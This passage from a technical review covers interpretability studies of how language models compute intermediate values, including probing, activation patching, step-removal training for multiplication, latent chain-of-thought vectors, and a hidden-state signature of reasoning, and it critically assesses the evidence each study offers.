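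Before Qwen2.5-32B began to write, a probe predicted B, which needs only one step, with 67.4% accuracy. This is below the threshold but far better than guessing. Some of this accuracy may come from the probe computing B itself instead of reading a value the model had already computed. If the activations encode two numbers x and y linearly, a linear classifier can add them by giving each candidate sum s the score s(x + y) − s²/2, which is highest when s = x + y. The problems mix addition and subtraction, which makes this harder but doesn't rule it out.

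Before the model started writing, the probe read the unneeded value C almost as well as B, and in Qwen2.5-32B slightly better (64.4% against 62.8%). The model seems to start on both sums while reading and to drop C only when it writes, whereas Kudo and colleagues suggest that it efficiently avoids computing values it doesn't need.

To find out what the written values depend on, the researchers swapped activations between problems in Qwen2.5-7B, four layers at a time over the length of one equation, and kept the rest of the written solution fixed. The value the model wrote for B changed when they swapped the activations at the written "B = 2 + 3", but hardly ever when they swapped those at the same equation in the question. The 5 in "A = 1 + 5" depended on the written "B = 5" and not on "B = 2 + 3", so the model was reusing the written result instead of repeating the addition. Some other models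 also depended weakly on the question.

This solution format repeats everything the next step requires, so the model doesn't need to look back. When the examples in the prompt showed only the results ("B = 5, A = 6"), probe accuracy before writing rose to 69.7% for B and 34.8% for A. When they showed only the final answer, it was 69.1% for B and 40.8% for A, and the model solved 77.8% of the problems. The weights were the same in every case, so changing the prompt was enough to make the model do part of the calculation while reading the question. A finetuned model that uses a new solution format could show the same shift even if finetuning hasn't changed what it can compute.

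Kudo and colleagues conclude that the written steps faithfully reflect how the models reach their answers. That conclusion may not extend to other tasks. The researchers behind *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* altered one written step, cut off the steps after it, and measured how much of its lead the correct answer lost:

loss = 100 × (LD_clean − LD_corrupt) / |LD_clean|

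Here LD is the score of the correct answer minus that of the best wrong one. When a step was wrong, LD on school mathematics fell by more than 96% for both Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek model. On logic problems, it fell by 84% for Llama and 21% for DeepSeek, but rose by 52.5% for Google's Gemma 2. Gemma solved 99% of these problems, apparently without relying on what it wrote.

The same study found the reverse mismatch in the bracket task, where a probe read the nesting depth from Gemma's activations with 82% accuracy but the model got none of the answers right. Guessing among a few closing brackets would sometimes succeed, so the model may have been failing at the answer format.

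### Multiplication with the steps gradually removed

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, changed the training instead of the prompt. They trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing any steps. One model saw only problems and answers, which they call standard finetuning. Another was trained with a method called implicit chain of thought. It began with full written solutions, and the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the front on each pass through the data until only the answer remained.

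Both models had two layers with four attention heads each and learned from the same 80,800 problems. Both started from random weights, so the comparison is between two kinds of training, not between a pretrained model and its finetuned version.

The step-removal model solved all 1,000 test problems after 13 passes. The standard model solved about 1%, even after 60 passes, and a standard model with 12 layers also solved about 1%. However, Bai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a finetuned model with two billion parameters reached 95%, so failure is not inevitable at every size.

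The standard model learned the first three digits from the right and the leftmost digit, but its loss on the four in the middle stopped improving. Its accuracy per digit was 81%. If that figure covers only the eight digits of the answer, the model got the middle four right at least 62% of the time on average. It therefore had a partial method for them that was much better than guessing but not good enough to get the whole answer right.

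Middle digits are hard because they depend on many products and a carry. Number the digits from the right, starting at 0, and let a and b be the two numbers. For each digit k of the answer, the running sum ĉ_k and the digit itself are

ĉ_k = (sum of all products a_i b_j with i + j = k) + ⌊ĉ_(k−1) / 10⌋

c_k = last digit of ĉ_k

For 47 × 36, the running sums are 42, then 21 + 24 + 4 = 49, then 12 + 4 = 16, and finally 1. Their last digits, read from right to left, give 1692. Each running sum contains all the information from earlier columns needed to compute the later digits.

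Bai and colleagues trained linear regressions to predict the running sum from the second layer, between its attention and feedforward parts, at the point where the model produces each digit. For the third to seventh digits, the average error was much smaller in the step-removal model than in the standard one. In the fourth digit's column, the running sum can be as high as 350, so a probe that is off by 5 has recovered the sum's approximate size but not the digit. A linear probe can't easily compute products of digits itself, as it can the simple sums above, so a precise prediction is better evidence about the model.

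In a second test, which didn't need a probe, the researchers changed one digit of the input and measured the effect on the score of each output digit. In the step-removal model, the scores of the middle output digits changed with every input digit that should affect them, while in the standard model some of these effects were missing.

The step-removal model stores pairs of digits at earlier positions. In the first layer, each head attends to one pair at a time and stores the sum of the two digits' vectors at the current position. A later part of the model still has to turn the pair into a product. When the model produces a digit, heads in the second layer attend to the positions that hold the right pairs. For the third digit, for example, the position of b₂ holds the pair a₁, b₁ from one head and a₀, b₂ from another. MechanisticProbe would miss most of this structure, which depends on individual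 heads and earlier positions.

The researchers also report that the step-removal model arranges the ten digits in a pattern of waves, like the Fourier features in pretrained models. Six waves explained a median of 84% to 99% of the variation in the weights and activations they examined. But six waves, one of them constant, would explain about 56% of the variation in ten random numbers, so the 84% is weaker evidence than it looks. The perfect fit they report after adding further waves is not evidence of such a pattern, because the full set of ten waves can fit any ten numbers exactly.

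If the standard model fails because it doesn't form the running sum, training it to form one should help. Bai and colleagues attached a linear regression to two heads in the second layer and added its error to the usual loss:

L = L_LM + λ · average of (predicted ĉ_k − true ĉ_k)²

The average covers both heads and all eight digits, and λ sets the weight of the new term. With this addition, the two-layer model reached 99% accuracy without seeing written steps. A probe's success on this model would prove little, because the model was trained to represent the running sum. The jump in accuracy from 1% to 99% is better evidence, because it shows that training the model to represent this value lets it learn the task. It does not show that the step-removal model uses the running sum in the same way, which would require changing the value inside that model. The two successful models had similar but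 not identical attention patterns. In the model with the added loss, a single head attended to all the necessary digits at once.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes the explanation, attributing the distant dependencies to writing numbers as a single row of tokens rather than to multiplication itself. When the digit products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, a model that repeatedly applies a local rule needs only 321 parameters to multiply. This is a good argument against treating multiplication as inherently hard for neural networks. But language models receive numbers in a row, so the comparison between the two kinds of training still holds.

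Models finetuned by Balesni and colleagues could combine two-hop facts only when they wrote out the steps. Step removal might also help with these facts, though multiplication is an easier case because the prompt contains all the inputs.

### Steps in unwritten vectors

A model can also do extra computation before answering without writing words. CODI (continuous chain of thought via self-distillation) trains one network as both teacher and student. The teacher writes out every intermediate value, while the student produces a fixed number of vectors that it never converts into words, and then answers. Training also makes the student's activations just before the answer more similar to the teacher's.

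*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* applies this method to a three-layer transformer with six unwritten vectors. The task starts from s₁ = x₁ and repeats the rule

s_t = s_(t−1) · x_t + 1 (modulo 50)

With the inputs 3, 7 and 4, s₂ is 3 × 7 + 1 = 22, and s₃ is 22 × 4 + 1 = 89, which becomes 39 after subtracting 50. This is a two-hop problem, with 22 as the intermediate value.

On two-hop problems, a linear probe could read s₂ almost perfectly at all six unwritten vectors. It could read the last input, x₃, with about 85% accuracy at the answer token, but not at any of the six vectors. When x₃ was wrong, only restoring the correct activations at the answer token repaired the answer. The model therefore computes s₂ in the unwritten vectors, copies x₃ directly to the answer token and combines the two there.

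The researchers used two interventions to find out which positions matter for s₂. In one, they let the answer token attend only to the question and one of eight positions (the six vectors and the markers before and after them). In the other, they replaced the activations at one position with those from a problem with the same x₃ but a different s₂, and counted how often the model gave the other problem's answer.

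| Position | Correct answers when only this position is visible | Switched answers after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 4.9% | 90.1% |
| Vector 1 | 87% | 80.1% |
| Vector 2 | 97% | 71.5% |
| Vector 5 | 47% | 0.5% |
| Vector 6 | 28% | 0% |
| End marker | 4% | 0% |

The two columns differ because the vectors form a sequence. A swap at the start marker changes every later vector, although the answer token reads almost nothing from the marker directly. A swap at vector 5 leaves the original s₂ in the earlier vectors, where the answer token can still read it. The later vectors hold copies that the model could partly use but does not need. Probing them would recover the right value even though it no longer affects the answer at that point.

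With three hops, both intermediate values usually appeared in order, the second near the end marker, though in some training runs only the second was readable. From four hops on, only the last intermediate value, or sometimes the last two, could be read from the vectors, even at 31 hops. Varying the number of vectors between 1 and 20 made little difference, so lack of space does not explain why the earlier values were unreadable.

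The researchers attribute this to information lost in modular arithmetic. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 leaves only five possible results, so the earlier state hardly matters afterwards. Of the inputs from 1 to 49, 29 share a factor with 50, and multiplying by any of them merges some states in this way. With a prime modulus, no input merges states, and the answer depends on all the inputs. When the modulus was 41, the last intermediate value was no longer readable either, and accuracy over all lengths up to 32 numbers was 8.7%, compared with 44.0% for modulus 50 and 91.1% for modulus 48. A model that wrote out its steps reached 100% with all three moduli.

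Accuracy with other moduli suggests that lost information explains the results better than whether the modulus is prime. CODI reached only 16.7% with 46, which is not prime. Since 46 is 2 × 23, almost every step preserves the information in the remainder after division by 23, so the model can discard little and still get the right answer. The researchers also built a task without arithmetic, using arbitrary functions on 50 states. When no function merged states, the trace of the last value disappeared on long problems.

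The partial pattern may therefore be a shortcut that the task allows rather than a compressed version of the whole calculation. The choice of data could strengthen this impression, because the probes used only problems that the model answered correctly, and on long problems those are likely to be the ones where a recent step erased most of the history.

When the researchers removed both the teacher's task of writing the steps and the matching of activations, the late intermediate values were no longer reliably readable. Removing only the matching had little effect, so learning to write the steps shaped what the network computed when it wasn't writing them. In an ordinary three-layer model trained only on answers, by contrast, every intermediate value became readable in turn as the model read a five-hop problem, but almost none were readable in a five-layer version. The three-layer model was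 also less accurate than CODI across all lengths (25.8% against 44.0% with modulus 50), so a complete set of readable steps is not a reliable sign of the better model.

### A hidden-state signature that weakens after finetuning

On difficult mathematics, researchers rarely know which intermediate values to look for. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, instead measured how much a model's activations change as it writes. Let h(t, l) be the vector at token t after layer l. For each token, they compute

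- the change since the previous token, ‖h(t, l) − h(t − 1, l)‖
- the change made by the layer, ‖h(t, l) − h(t, l − 1)‖

StALT is a weighted average, over all layers and tokens, of the change since the previous token. Each layer's weight is proportional to the exponential of its change, so layers that make large changes count more.

In reasoning models, StALT tended to be higher for correct solutions than for incorrect ones, especially in mathematics and science. It predicted correctness about as well as preferring shorter solutions did. For Qwen3-4B, it had an AUC of 0.69 on MATH500 and 0.84 on school mathematics, against 0.71 and 0.83 for length. It still had some predictive value among solutions of similar length. StALT was also higher in the trained version of Qwen3-4B than in the base version, and higher still when the trained version used its extended thinking mode.

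Furuya and Tanimura then finetuned Qwen3-4B on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to a set of mathematics problems and tested it on the same problems. During training, accuracy rose slightly while StALT fell steadily. Solutions also became shorter, but more gradually. The researchers think the model came to rely more on memorised patterns and less on internal computation.

The small gain in accuracy counts against this reading. The model trained on the test problems and their answers, so memorising the solutions should have raised its accuracy sharply. It could have memorised common phrases and solution patterns without the answers, but this might make its reasoning more efficient as well as less thorough. Without a test on new problems, the experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

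StALT could also fall for reasons unrelated to reasoning. It depends on which tokens the model writes, and finetuning taught the model to write like R1, so the comparison has the same confound as Harrasse and colleagues' study of regimes. The score also isn't adjusted for the size of the activations, so finetuning that made all the vectors 10% shorter would lower it even if the model computed the same things. Size affects the weighting too. A layer whose change is larger by 5 gets about 150 times the weight, so a single layer can dominate the score.

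Average StALT can be misleading because correct answers have higher scores, so the average depends partly on accuracy. When the researchers prompted the original model with half of R1's solution, average StALT fell, but with the full solution it returned almost to its starting level. StALT had kept falling among both correct and incorrect answers, but the average recovered because more answers were correct. This effect cannot explain the drop after finetuning, since a rise in accuracy should have increased the average.

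A more informative comparison would run both versions of the model on the same written solutions, adjust for the size of the activations and include problems outside the training data. It would also need a control finetuned on R1's solutions to unrelated problems, so that it learned R1's style without seeing the answers to the test problems. If StALT fell as much in the control, memorised solutions could not be the main cause. Even then, StALT measures only how much the activations change, so a lower score could mean that the model skips a step, computes it with smaller changes or reads it from the text.
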